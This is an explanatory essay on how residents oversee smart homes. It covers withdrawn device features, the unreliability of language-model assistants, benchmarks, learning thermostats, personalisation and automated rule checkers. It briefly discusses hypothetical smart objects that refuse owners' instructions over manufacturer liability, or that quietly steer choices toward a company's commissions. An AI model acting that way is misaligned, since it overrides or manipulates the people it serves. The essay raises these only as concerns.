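In 2021 Amazon gave some of its Echo speakers a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let them process spoken requests on the device. In March 2025 it told owners by email that the setting would stop working on the 28th because new AI features relied on the processing power of Amazon's cloud, according to Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025). Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that the email went out on 14 March, apparently only to people who had the setting switched on. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* adds that Amazon made no public announcement.

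Few people can have lost much when Amazon removed the setting. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that it existed on only three models, and only for users in the United States who had set their device to English. In *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, the blogger mjtsai says he did not know his Echo had the setting until he read that Amazon was removing it. Even with the setting on, the speaker sent audio to Amazon for calls, messages and some other features.

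Amazon pointed out that customers could still choose not to have their recordings saved. This is a weaker protection, because the audio leaves the house either way. People who choose it also lose the features that personalise the speaker, according to The Conversation (2025). Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that one of these is voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is talking.

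An owner who checked in February would have found that her Amazon speaker processed her requests locally, but by April this was no longer true. Amazon warned people who used the local-processing setting two weeks before removing it, but they could only accept the change or stop using the speaker. Low use is a good reason not to build another setting like it, but a weaker reason to take it away from people who had chosen it and may have bought the speaker because of it.

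### The thermostats that lost their app

Google gave the owners of its earliest Nest thermostats much more warning. In April 2025 it announced that support would end on 25 October, according to CE Pro's *Google to End Support for Early Nest Learning Thermostats* (2025). This affected models launched in 2011 and 2012 and a European version from 2014. Digital Trends' *Google’s Nest thermostat cull is a warning to all smart home users* quotes Google's explanation that the early hardware had become increasingly hard to update. Google offered American owners a new thermostat for $149.99, nearly half the usual price.

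After Google ended support for first- and second-generation Nest thermostats, owners could still set the temperature on the thermostat itself. *Google Ending support for Gen 1&2 Nest Thermostats*, a forum post that reproduces Google's email, indicates that existing schedules would continue. According to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, owners could no longer check or change the thermostat from a phone, and it no longer combined information from other devices to work out whether anyone was home. Nest Protect alarms also disconnected from it, so they could no longer turn off the heating in an emergency.

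Anyone in a cold room can still notice the cold and turn the dial, so most of the control that matters day to day survived. Losing the emergency shut-off is more serious because nothing seems wrong without it. Someone who linked the alarm to the thermostat ten years ago may have forgotten. A tenant might never have known about the link, and Google's email went to the account holder.

The thermostats also stopped getting security updates. They still send diagnostic logs to Google, although owners can no longer check the thermostats from their phones. With a legal minimum support period, buyers would at least know how long these functions should last.

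### When a language model runs the home

Older voice assistants mostly matched a request to one of a fixed set of commands. If the assistant recognized "turn off the lights" correctly, it did the same thing every time. Newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model generates the commands anew for each request, so the same request can produce different actions even when nobody has updated the system.

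Some of the variation is deliberate, because these models usually choose at random among likely continuations. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely continuation, but *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that conversations remained highly unreliable even then. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change one word, which then affects every later word. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) names other causes, including unannounced updates by the model's provider.

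The input also varies more than the user realises. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a date hidden in a model's instructions affected its answers, while repeated runs with the same date gave identical results. In a home, the input may include the time, the state of every device and what people said earlier, so the system can receive a different input each time someone says "make it cosy".

Much of this variation is harmless. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters only if it reaches the process under control. An assistant can word its confirmation differently each time it locks a door, as long as it locks the right door.

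Average scores can hide variation in individual answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same task three times. Its success rate was close to 96 per cent each time, but the number of valid answers differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements it had to test. In *ARIA* (2026), an AI agent tested a car's touchscreen software, repeating each of six scenarios five times under identical conditions. In 25 of the 30 runs, the result was the usual one for that scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error, rather than from runs that reached opposite verdicts. Doing nothing is usually safer than doing the wrong thing for a home assistant too.

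A system that varies takes much longer to check. Suppose a resident wants to be 95 per cent sure that her coffee routine fails less than once in 20 attempts. If each attempt is independent, she needs 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At one coffee a day, this would take her about two months. In the earlier calculation, one device is updated about that often on average, so her result might already describe an old version by the time she has it.

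### How Alexa+ and Gemini for Home have performed

A column from The Verge, reposted by Digitpatrox (2025), reports that Alexa+, the language-model version of Amazon's assistant, did not reliably run the writer's coffee routine and gave a different explanation almost every time. The writer found the new assistants better at conversation but worse at basic tasks than the limited, reliable ones they replaced.

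The old assistants were not always reliable either. A Consumer Reports reviewer found that the original Alexa had become so much buggier in recent years that he began moving his smart home off it before Alexa+ arrived. He considers the new version much better at understanding people.

Reports on Gemini for Home, Google's replacement for its Assistant, are similarly mixed. Android Authority's *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable* (2026) describes commands that work one day and fail the next, and a shopping list that included "babies" instead of Baileys. The writer, who had no logs to consult, suspected her internet connection, then her use of two languages, then a test programme she had joined, but concluded that none was to blame. She acknowledges that Google had made its automations much more powerful. Her complaints cover both the old assistant and the new one,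 so they do not show that the language model caused the faults.

Android Authority's *I just got Gemini on my Google Home and Nest speakers* describes a reviewer who got Gemini later and found it slower and less predictable than Assistant. The nearest speaker answered only two or three of the reviewer's 10 to 15 commands a day. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* reports slow answers but few errors during a week of questions about what the home's camera had seen. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini voor smart homes zorgt voor verwarring en bugs bij gebruikers* describes a user who could no longer set alarms or control his lights, while others in the same discussion had no trouble with either.

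These accounts can't show how often the assistants fail, because people whose lights work rarely write about them. They suggest that the same product behaves very differently from home to home, so buyers can't rely on someone else's good review. Google does not let users who regret switching to Gemini return to Assistant, according to BGR's *5 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Google Home Speakers*, so they can only hope that updates will help. In November 2026 Google was still issuing updates, including a fix for what Morgan (2026), in *Google’s latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to*, called "a big problem" with its newest speaker.

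### Tests in simulated homes

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each. Some requests were impossible, such as adjusting an air purifier in a room that had none, and in those cases the model was supposed to report an error. A request counted as a success only if the model got every part of it right.

GPT-4o succeeded on 0 per cent of requests that involved several devices and were impossible in every part, but on 62 per cent when its instructions included four worked examples. The best model overall, o3-mini with examples, succeeded on 74 per cent of all requests but only 38 per cent of those that mixed possible and impossible parts.

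The 38 per cent understates how well o3-mini handled individual operations. The mixed requests averaged about six operations each, and o3-mini scored 86 per cent on F1, a measure that gives credit for each correct operation. A model that gets each operation right 85 per cent of the time will get six in a row right about 38 per cent of the time. But a resident who asks for six things and gets five still has to find out which one is missing.

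*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested newer but mostly inexpensive models on 250 of the mixed requests. The best had an F1 score of 90 per cent, which is only slightly above o3-mini's and within the margin of error of about six points. The paper does not report how often a whole request succeeded, but the same rough calculation suggests about half the time.

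They also wrote 50 harder cases, including cloud outages, sensors that disagree and updates that someone has to reverse. They reported results for 25 of these, on which the models scored between 33 and 49 per cent. Such an assistant would therefore be least reliable when something in the home had changed. However, the set is small, and the scoring compares the model's commands with one reference answer, so a different but sensible recovery could count as a failure.

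*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, checks the final state of a simulated home, including whether the model left unrelated devices alone. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 13 models tested, when it could query the home before acting.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simple commands | 94% |
| Commands involving several devices or conditions | 84% |
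| Ambiguous requests | 92% |
| Setting up automations | 64% |
| All tasks | 85% |

When the model instead got a summary of the whole home at the start, it succeeded on 71 per cent of the automations. In both arrangements, the models that the researchers compared across home sizes did worse in a house with 135 devices than in small flats. A wrong automation is worse than a wrong command because it can keep running for months after the conversation that created it.

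Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best assistants could do by late 2026. A benchmark result, too, applies only to the version the researchers tested.

### Running the home locally

Running the software inside the house is the obvious protection against distant failures. It would have spared the owners of the beds, and the withdrawn Echo setting was a form of local operation. But local software can still change, because a device that works without the internet can install a bad update when it connects.

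Local control also takes work. Home Assistant, a popular free program that runs a home from the user's own computer, requires so much expertise to set up and maintain that non-technical users may give up on it, according to Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez. They recommend running the language model at home too, but when they tried, their machine ran out of memory, so they used a hosting service.

Smaller models need less memory. *AdaHome* (2026) describes an assistant built on small local models and tested in a simulated home with 12 devices. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that models of this size rarely answered consistently when asked the same multiple-choice question again. Training a model for a specific task may partly compensate for this inconsistency. After Li and colleagues trained a small model on their household requests, it beat GPT-4o given examples on every type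 of task, but it still got fewer than 70 per cent of valid or mixed requests involving several devices completely right.

A more promising arrangement is to have the language model write an ordinary trigger-action rule once, then let that rule run the home. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez had their assistant produce working automations for Home Assistant this way. The model might write a different rule if asked again, but the existing rule doesn't change, and the resident can test it before relying on it. The resident still has to understand the rule, though, and the models in *SMH-Bench* did worst at writing automations.

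### Freezing versions, sending notices and keeping logs

If updates make a device hard to oversee, its owner could decline them. Researchers avoid such changes when they can, as in *Belief-State Engine*, whose experiments used a fixed version of a commercial model wherever the provider offered one. A resident could likewise keep her smart lock on the version she had tested.

Freezing a device's software makes it less secure, because attackers keep finding holes in old software. Suppose each frozen device has a 5 per cent chance per year of developing a publicly known flaw. With 30 such devices, the chance that at least one has a flaw after a year is 79 per cent. Freezing makes most sense for a device that can work offline, such as an old thermostat that its owner disconnects from the Wi-Fi, and least sense for a camera or lock that anyone on the internet can try to reach. Freezing would not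 have helped the beds, because the failure was not in their own software.

Manufacturers could avoid much of this conflict by separating security repairs from new features, so that owners could accept the first and decline the second. But maintaining several versions at once would cost money, and some repairs unavoidably change how a device behaves. Letting owners go back to the previous version for a month would be cheaper. The owners of the broken washer-dryers could then have undone the update instead of trying one factory reset after another.

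Notices take even less effort, but the home with 30 devices would receive 183 a year. Their candour also depends on the company that writes them. When Samsung brought advertisements to its fridges, it presented them as a feature in the list of changes, according to Android Authority's *Not even your kitchen is safe from ads after Samsung's new update* (2025). Owners could avoid the advertisements, at least at first, by choosing certain screen themes. Useful notices would cover only changes in what the device does, and would explain how to refuse or reverse them.

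Logs help when a notice has failed. The man in Avdic and Vermeulen's study whose speaker stopped turning on one light suspected an update but couldn't tell whose. With a single log of every update and command in the house, he might have seen, for example, that the lamp's software changed the day before the requests began to fail. That wouldn't prove the update was the cause, but he would have known which company to call.

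If the system uses a language model, the log also has to record the model's version and all the input the model received, including the date and the state of the devices, or nobody will be able to reproduce a mistake. Such a log is a detailed record of life in the household, so it should stay in the house, where the resident can read it and decide whether to show it to anyone else.

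## Whether personalisation makes the system follow the user's wishes

A system that learns a resident's wishes needs fewer commands from her, and if it learned them well enough, she might not need to read its log or supervise it in other ways. The home with 40 devices in the earlier calculation made 800 decisions a day. If its software got 90 per cent right, the resident would have 80 to correct, but at 99 per cent she would have eight. She would also need less technical knowledge, because she would not have to write rules or work out how they combine.

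Brey gives three reasons to doubt that personalisation makes a system follow its user's wishes. He expects smart objects to guess wrong often, because people have trouble finding out what they want, cannot foresee their preferences in every situation and change their minds. If the objects were nearly always right, their reasoning might be too complex for them to explain, and users would have to choose between distrusting the machine and distrusting themselves. Companies could also build their own interests into the user's profile. Brey published this argument five years before the first mass-market American thermostat that learned from its owner, so the argument can now be compared with real products.

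### Stated and learned preferences

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which are stated in a profile, from implicit ones, which software infers. FOOD, a cooking assistant that Burzagli, Emiliani and colleagues describe in *Intelligent environments for all* (2021), relies on explicit preferences. When someone starts using it, she or a caregiver enters her tastes, state of health and any limits on her abilities. If she has trouble using her hands, FOOD suggests knives she can manage. A stated profile works from the first day and its owner knows what she put in it, but it covers only what the designers thought to ask and goes out of date when her answers change.

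A system that learns from behaviour doesn't have to ask people what they prefer, but it has to infer why they acted as they did. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes IoTGPT, a research system that uses records of how people operated their devices to build tables of the conditions they prefer. Because the tables describe conditions in the room, a preference learned with an air conditioner can be applied in a home that has only a fan and a motorised window. Participants assessed IoTGPT's settings for two sets of nine devices and consistently rated it highest for reflecting their preferences. This supports the case for personalisation, although rating settings in a study is different from living with them for months.

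### Living with a learning thermostat

*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports interviews with 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the first Nest thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The Nest took about a week to turn its owners' temperature changes into a schedule, which it then kept adapting. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and many worked in software. They probably understood it better than most lay users would, but they may also have adjusted it more often for fun, which would have given it a messier pattern to learn from.

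Most participants were satisfied with the Nest overall, largely because it was easy to read and they could control it from a phone. They were divided about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning did not work well.

One man was pleased with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His family had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was staying with them and disliked the heat, and the thermostat treated the lower setting as a new daily habit. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant called the Nest "arrogant" because it would not stay at the 75°F (24°C) chosen for the evening. Making the software respond more strongly to each change would help the second participant, who wanted a setting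 kept, but make things worse for the first household, which did not want a temporary change to become routine.

The Nest also had a feature called Auto-Away, which saved energy when the thermostat's motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. It could make the same mistake as the heating in the cold flat. A man working at home got hot and found that the temperature was about 80°F (27°C). He turned Auto-Away off, but for the next six hours he still walked past the thermostat once an hour so that its sensor would detect him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out.

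Participants were reluctant to give up these features and worked around their faults. One erased the schedule that the Nest had learned from his first week of playing with it, then limited himself to three changes a day so that it would learn a more sensible one. After nine months he found that it had stopped learning, apparently because he had deleted some temporary changes, and he thought this was probably his own fault. Many others regularly checked what the Nest had added to the schedule, so they had something new to supervise even though the software had reduced the work of programming.

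Some of these problems arose because the product was an early design with few sensors. A second motion sensor might have detected the man at his desk, but it would not have shown that a visitor was the reason for the lower temperature. Yang and Newman argue that more data and better models cannot fully solve the problem, because some behaviour is unpredictable, some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. Their findings support Brey's expectation of frequent mistakes, though mainly for people whose days vary.

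### What an override reveals

A thermostat that learns from its owner's corrections needs a way to interpret them. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning), reviewed 541 studies of home heating. They treat an override as an observable event with several possible explanations and look for evidence to distinguish them. The table lists five of these explanations with a suggested response to each.

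| Why someone changed the temperature | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| It predicted her needs wrongly | Correct the prediction |
| She wanted to decide for herself | Leave the decision to her |
| The household reached a compromise | Keep to it until they agree on something else |
| A vulnerable person needs more warmth | Keep the room warm while that person is there |
| The schedule cost too much | Look for savings that do not leave anyone cold |

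The last explanation shows that a system can record behaviour accurately and still badly misread it. If a family kept its living room at 16 degrees to limit its heating bill, software that copied the setting would treat a budget limit as a preference for cool rooms. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that harmful underheating can look like successful energy saving if nobody considers indoor conditions and what the household can afford.

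More data does not always help a system work out what a user wants. Suppose that in any week there is a 2 per cent chance that a resident has permanently come to prefer a cooler bedroom, and an 8 per cent chance that a guest who likes it cooler is staying for the week. Either would lead to the same lower setting every evening. If these are the only two explanations, then after one such evening the chance that the change is permanent is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 per cent, and after six evenings it is still 20 per cent. The software can tell the two explanations apart only when the guest leaves or the resident explains.

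Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception, so that the software ignores it when learning. A button labelled "just for now" would have solved the problem with the visiting daughter. They acknowledge that people may not always know at the time whether a change is exceptional. For example, someone who turns up the heating because she feels shivery does not yet know whether she will be ill for a day or a month.

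The absence of an override is just as hard to interpret. A cold resident may put on a jumper or move to another room, and the thermostat will record no override. She may also value the control itself. Korus-Du and colleagues report that people who feel in control can become more accepting of a room's temperature even before an adjustment has changed it. If so, a system that removes the need for adjustments may make residents less comfortable by weakening their sense of control.

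### Whether language models guess better

A resident can now tell an assistant why she wants something. For example, "Keep it cooler until Sunday because my daughter is here" would give the software the information the Nest lacked. But people tend to say less as they get used to talking to someone, and they may come to expect a familiar assistant to fill in the rest.

*PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models handle this, using 1,780 dialogues between invented people and a simulated home with 12 types of device. Each dialogue has four commands, each leaving out more than the one before. In one example, the first command asks for the bedroom air conditioner to be set to 26 degrees at 10 pm, while the last only asks the assistant to take care of the air conditioner tonight. To carry out the last command correctly, the assistant has to remember who is speaking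 and what that person chose before. In some dialogues, three people with different preferences share the home. In others, one person's preference depends on the conditions, so the previous setting may no longer be right.

All ten models did much worse as the commands became shorter. No model could be expected to guess a personal setting from "take care of it" alone, so the test that let the models look up earlier conversations is fairer. Even then, they were less accurate than with complete commands. This again supports Brey, but the models were of GPT-4o's generation, and the best ones available in late 2026 would probably do better. GPT-4o also wrote the commands, following a pattern taken from research on human conversation. Real families might leave out different things, or give the full instruction whenever it matters.

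An assistant can partly make up for this by asking what a short command means, as in the earlier rule for when to act, ask or wait. But answering each question takes some of the effort the short command was meant to save.

### Tests without the people concerned

The invented people in *PEC-Home* cannot say that the assistant has misunderstood them. *AdaHome* has a similar limitation. Its software reduces a command such as "I want to relax" to a core intent of one or two words, and part of its evaluation uses a language model to judge whether the assistant's actions satisfied the user's goal. The model can identify loud music as an odd response to most people who want to relax, but it cannot identify that a particular user relaxes to loud music, which is the kind of fact that a personalised system is supposed to learn.

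Burzagli and colleagues argue for environments that adapt to each person's abilities and circumstances. They illustrate this approach with four applications, and the table shows how the developers had evaluated them.

| Application | Who took part | What the evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|
| FOOD, for cooking | Designers and psychologists, two of whom stood in for users | Usability and usefulness |
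| CaLmi, for stress | 10 users | Relaxation programmes using several senses or sight alone |
| HypnOS, for sleep | 8 users | Six tasks with the phone app, and satisfaction |
| Never Again Alone, for loneliness | Psychology students | Reactions to the idea and its initial specifications |

The team tested FOOD's adaptations with three profiles: Gianni, who has cognitive limitations, Teresa, who has difficulty using her hands, and Sergio, who has low vision. Two psychologists spoke for these users so that the team could find problems early. This is a reasonable way to improve a prototype, but it cannot show whether a real person with Teresa's difficulty would hate being told which knife to use.

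Ten people tested CaLmi by wearing a wristband for three days and trying a relaxation programme when they felt stressed. Eight thought they were less stressed after the version that engaged several senses, which could combine pictures with sound, lighting and scent. By the wristband's measurements, six were calmer after it. If the two versions worked equally well, six or more of the ten would be calmer after this one by chance 38 per cent of the time. The two versions differed in how many senses they engaged, not in whether they were personalised, so even a much clearer result would not have shown that personalisation helped.

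HypnOS uses about 40 kinds of information, from heart rate to coffee drinking, to recommend ways to sleep better. Its eight users could operate the app and liked it, but the evaluation did not measure whether they slept better. Never Again Alone suggests activities or neighbours to contact when someone in a group seems lonely. Its developers simulated seven households in an apartment building and planned a trial in shared housing near Florence, which the pandemic delayed.

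The paper argues for a design approach and does not claim to prove that all four applications work, but these tests do not show whether any of them followed its users' wishes better than an ordinary program would have. A direct test of a learning thermostat would randomly assign each week to either the learned schedule or one the resident had set herself. If she rated each week without knowing which schedule was running, her ratings would show whether the learning had added anything.

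### If the guesses were nearly always right

Brey imagines a home that infers its owner wants to hear a 1920s jazz tune at a loud volume, or to order two hundred bottles of Chardonnay, but cannot explain why. The owner hardly needs an explanation for the jazz, because she will know within seconds whether she wants it and can turn it off. The wine, however, costs a lot of money before she has tasted it. Explanations therefore matter most for actions that she can't judge by their immediate effects or easily reverse.

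Brey assumes that systems will become harder to explain as they become more accurate, but the first Nest was already hard to understand when it was making frequent mistakes. It did not explain its behaviour, and one owner wrote in his diary that its instructions called for trust, "perhaps before trust is earned".

A more accurate system could also be easier to inspect, depending on how it stores what it has learned. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* describes several forms of storage, including ordinary sentences and embeddings, which are lists of numbers. A resident could read and correct the sentence "likes the bedroom cool, except when ill", but not a list of 500 numbers. In one of *AdaHome*'s arrangements, the model must draft its reasoning in at most eight words before it acts. The draft would fit on a wall display, but it might not state what actually determined the action.

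Readable profiles do not settle what a system should do when its measurements conflict with how the user says she feels. This problem could already have arisen with CaLmi. Eight participants reported less stress after the richer programme, but the wristband data showed only six to be calmer, so at least two people felt a benefit that their bodily signals did not show. If they simply wanted to feel better, the programme had worked, but a system that gave priority to the wristband data would treat it as a failure and might recommend something else.

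### Whose goals the profile serves

Knowing what someone prefers also makes it easier to steer them. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that used data on each customer's movements and preferred temperatures to automatically adjust the thermostat's schedule over several weeks. The new schedule used 5 to 10 per cent less heating and cooling on average. The company said this would not sacrifice comfort, and customers could change the temperature or the schedule at any time.

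Many customers would have welcomed lower bills, and this was far milder than the electricity company's lock on thermostats in Colorado. But as well as learning its owner's choices, the thermostat was now also moving them towards a goal the manufacturer had set, in steps she was less likely to notice than one large change. If she did not object, the software could easily have wrongly treated the result as her preference.

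According to Brey, businesses could gain this kind of influence by helping to design the software or by accessing it over the network. He thinks smart objects may emphasise needs that a company can profit from and play down others. He also imagines an object that rejects an instruction because its manufacturer fears being sued or an insurer considers the action too risky.

As with the fridge that left out a cheaper shop, an owner may not notice commercial influence, because it can affect the system's choices without making them much worse. Suppose a system that orders wine predicts that its owner would rate one bottle 80 out of 100 and another 78. The second bottle's seller pays a commission, for which the software adds five points, so the system orders that bottle by 83 to 80. The owner enjoys it almost as much as she would have enjoyed the other and has no reason to complain. A company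 that counted overrides would conclude that the system was following her wishes.

Samsung put advertisements on fridges that people had already bought, which shows that manufacturers will use home devices to sell things. But those advertisements are visible, and neither the fridges nor the Nest feature is evidence of secret commissions inside a learned profile. Brey identifies a strong motive for such commissions, but how common they are is unknown.

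### Two people in one room

Even a perfect and honest profile of each person may not determine what the system should do when they are together. Suppose one person wants a room at 19 degrees, another wants 23, and each is satisfied within one degree either way. Brey suggests that a smart heating system would have to calculate some mean value in such a case. The table shows the result at each temperature. Its last column adds the squares of the two people's distances from their ideal temperatures, a common measure of error in machine learning.

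| Temperature | Prefers 19 | Prefers 23 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Satisfied | Too cold | 16 |
| 20 | Satisfied | Too cold | 10 |
| 21 | Too warm | Too cold | 8 |
| 22 | Too warm | Satisfied | 10 |
| 23 | Too warm | Satisfied | 16 |

The average, 21 degrees, has the smallest error but is the only temperature in the table that satisfies neither person. With a tolerance of one degree, an average suits both people only if their preferences are no more than two degrees apart. The software has the correct preferences for both, but its designer chose a measure of success that ranks two mildly uncomfortable people above one comfortable person and one very uncomfortable one. That ranking may be fairer, but it depends on how the designer weighs one person's comfort against the other's, which does not follow from knowing what each of them wants.

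A system that learns from adjustments to the dial may not reach a fair average. If one person prefers 23 degrees and another prefers 19, and the first adjusts the dial three times as often, the average adjustment is (3 × 23 + 19)/4, or 22 degrees, which satisfies the first person but is too warm for the second. One Nest owner who lived with two other people wondered how it would treat everyone's adjustments. Another set the schedule by hand to suit his own preferences, because he did not want it to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low.

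Korus-Du and colleagues point out that technical comfort standards do not determine whose preference should govern a shared home. The occupants may find a better answer than a thermostat that only has data on temperature, because they can consider other changes. If a blanket makes the room feel two degrees warmer, the person who prefers 23 degrees will be comfortable between 20 and 22, so 20 degrees suits both occupants. They could also heat two rooms differently or take turns.

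### Settings that are easy to revise

One person's needs can also change from hour to hour. For *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five mothers of autistic children aged 8 to 11 and analysed posts on Chinese social media. One mother used bright light when her daughter was studying, warmer light when she was resting and a night light when she was upset. The family usually changed the lights by voice because, she said, automatic adjustment "can easily make mistakes". A fixed profile that dimmed the lights for an autistic child would not have suited this girl when she was studying.

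A diagnosis is also a poor guide to what a particular child will like. One boy calmed down when a speaker played familiar music, but covered his ears and threw small toys when it misheard him and kept playing the wrong song. Family posts that were not about autism showed similar differences. Six described children frightened by a robot vacuum cleaner, while in another, a parent turned one on to help a baby sleep.

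Some of the children's wishes were clear only to someone who knew the child. When one boy noticed a camera pointing at him, he would turn his back, cover the lens or demand that his mother turn the camera off. She understood that he objected to being filmed, though he could not fully explain why, and she sometimes switched it off. A system that learned from the camera alone might have treated the covered lens as a fault and sent an alert to have it cleared.

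Xiang and colleagues recommend profiles that families can easily revise, instead of permanent settings based on a diagnosis. They want families to choose whether each action is automatic, suggested or manual, and to be able to stop or undo an automation immediately. They also want children to be able to express preferences through simple choices, demonstrations or behaviour. This advice comes from what a few families described, and nobody has yet tested whether homes designed this way work better. The researchers did not interview any children, so the advice also depends on how well the mothers understood their children.

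Even when a system is easy to revise, families still have work to do. When a smart speaker misunderstood one boy, his mother calmed him, worked out what he had meant and rephrased the question so that the speaker could handle it. In another family, a girl disliked her smart toothbrush telling her which way to brush, so a relative replaced the instructions with a children's song that told her the same things. The relative could do this because he or she worked in the field, whereas the mother who changed the lights by voice needed no such help.

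## Whether software can do the checking for the user

Few families have a relative who works in the field and can sort out their devices. Auditing software checks, monitors or explains another system for the user. It could do part of the relative's job, including finding the faulty rules that people in the experiments missed. The table lists five kinds of auditing software and what each could have done for the woman in the cold flat.

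| What the software does | When it works | In the cold flat |
|---|---|---|
| Checks rules | Before they run | Nothing, because "if nobody is home, set the heating to 16" is a sensible rule |
| Blocks unsafe actions | Just before a device acts | Nothing, because 16 degrees is not dangerous |
| Writes or repairs rules to meet a goal | At set-up, or after a fault | Little, because the new rules would rely on the same sensors |
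| Watches network traffic | All the time | Shown that the hub contacted the manufacturer's server at three o'clock |
| Explains events | Afterwards | Told her that the hall was quiet and her phone was far away |

The software had wrongly inferred that she was out, so only an explanation would have helped her much. Checkers are better at finding problems that arise when individually sensible rules combine.

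### A door that locks during a fire

Model checking is a thorough way to test rules before they run. It builds a simplified model of the home and searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated requirement. Suppose a front door has an electric lock and two rules:

- **Rule 1:** When the alarm detects smoke, unlock the front door.
- **Rule 2:** When everyone has left, lock the front door.

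The requirement is that the door stays unlocked while there is smoke. The model needs three facts: whether there is smoke, whether the hub is in "home" or "away" mode, and whether the door is locked. Each has two possible values, so there are eight possible states. The two that combine smoke with a locked door break the requirement.

The checker starts from the system's state on an ordinary night and tries every event that could come next. The possible events are smoke starting or clearing and the hub switching between "home" and "away". After each event, the checker applies the rules and records the resulting state, and it continues until it finds no new states. A forbidden state is only two events away from the starting state.

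| Step | Event | Rule that acts | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The family is asleep | None | No smoke, "home", locked |
| 1 | The alarm detects smoke | Rule 1 | Smoke, "home", unlocked |
| 2 | The sensors have detected no movement for ninety minutes, so the hub switches to "away" | Rule 2 | Smoke, "away", **locked** |
| 3 | Someone wakes and moves, so the hub switches to "home" | None | Smoke, "home", **locked** |

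If the hub had switched to "away" before the fire, Rule 1 would have acted last and left the door unlocked, so a resident who tested the rules in that order would have found nothing wrong. Step 3 does not undo the mistake, because Rule 1 responds only at the moment smoke appears. The model contains nothing about sleep, but the check still finds the fault because it allows the hub to switch to "away" at any time, rightly or wrongly.

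Changing Rule 2 to "when everyone has left and there is no smoke, lock the front door" fixes this. A second check then shows that the home can reach six states, none of which combines smoke with a locked door.

One of the six is still a problem. If smoke clears while the house really is empty, the door stays unlocked, because everyone left earlier and Rule 2 will not act again. The original rules had the same fault, but the checker did not report it because nobody had stated a requirement about burglars. Adding a third rule, "when smoke clears and nobody is home, lock the front door", fixes the fault.

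The result also holds only for the events in the model. If someone can lock the door from an app during the fire, the repaired rules fail again, and the home needs another rule that unlocks the door whenever it locks while there is smoke.

### Faults in published apps

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) automates this kind of check for apps on SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. It extracts a model from an app's source code and either confirms that the app meets each requirement or gives a sequence of events that breaks the requirement. It can also combine several apps into one model. In one example, three apps together lock the front door when there is smoke, although no single app connects smoke with the lock. The first turns on a light when there is smoke, the second switches the house to "home" mode when the light comes on, and the third locks the door when the mode changes.

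A model checker can check far more combinations than a person can because it processes large groups of states together. Celik and colleagues cite earlier work on models with more than 10²⁰ states. Soteria also merges values that make no difference to the rules. If an app only ever sets a thermostat to 68°F, the thermostat's 45 possible temperatures become two states, "68" and "anything else". Extracting a model with 180 states took about 17 seconds on a laptop, and checking a requirement took milliseconds.

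The team tested 65 apps against 35 requirements. Nine of the 30 apps that users had shared on a forum broke at least one. The 35 official apps all passed, which the team attributes to Samsung's strict manual review. But reviewing apps one at a time had not prevented combinations of apps from breaking requirements. The team examined 28 groups of apps that might run together, and three groups broke 11 requirements. All three included official apps. In one group, a change of mode turned off devices that included a security system and a smoke detector.

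The team confirmed by hand that every violation it reported was real, but a violation is not always a mistake. Eight forum users replied when the team asked about the flagged apps. One app sounded an alarm when its flood sensor detected no water, and a user explained that this told him when to water his trees at Christmas. Another turned lights on and off in an empty house, which could make it look occupied.

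Soteria also found 17 of 20 violations in deliberately flawed apps. It gave one false warning and missed two violations that it was not designed to detect, including a leak of private data. The same team wrote the checker and the flawed apps, so the result is weak evidence of how Soteria would handle faults that its designers had not thought of.

### Blocking an action as it happens

A year later, *IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel) moved the check to the moment when a device is about to act. The software adds code to each app that sends the app's intended action to a checker, which allows or blocks it. In the smoke example, IoTGuard would block the lock command at step 2, and nobody would have to foresee the sequence that led to it. The check added about 0.09 seconds to a response that took about half a second, so residents would hardly notice it.

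IoTGuard blocked all 12 violations that the team had planted in 20 flawed apps, including a door that locked during smoke. In a simulated home with 29 devices, it then blocked actions by 11 of 65 published apps and online rules. Nobody lived in this home, so the test could not show how often residents would have wanted the blocked actions.

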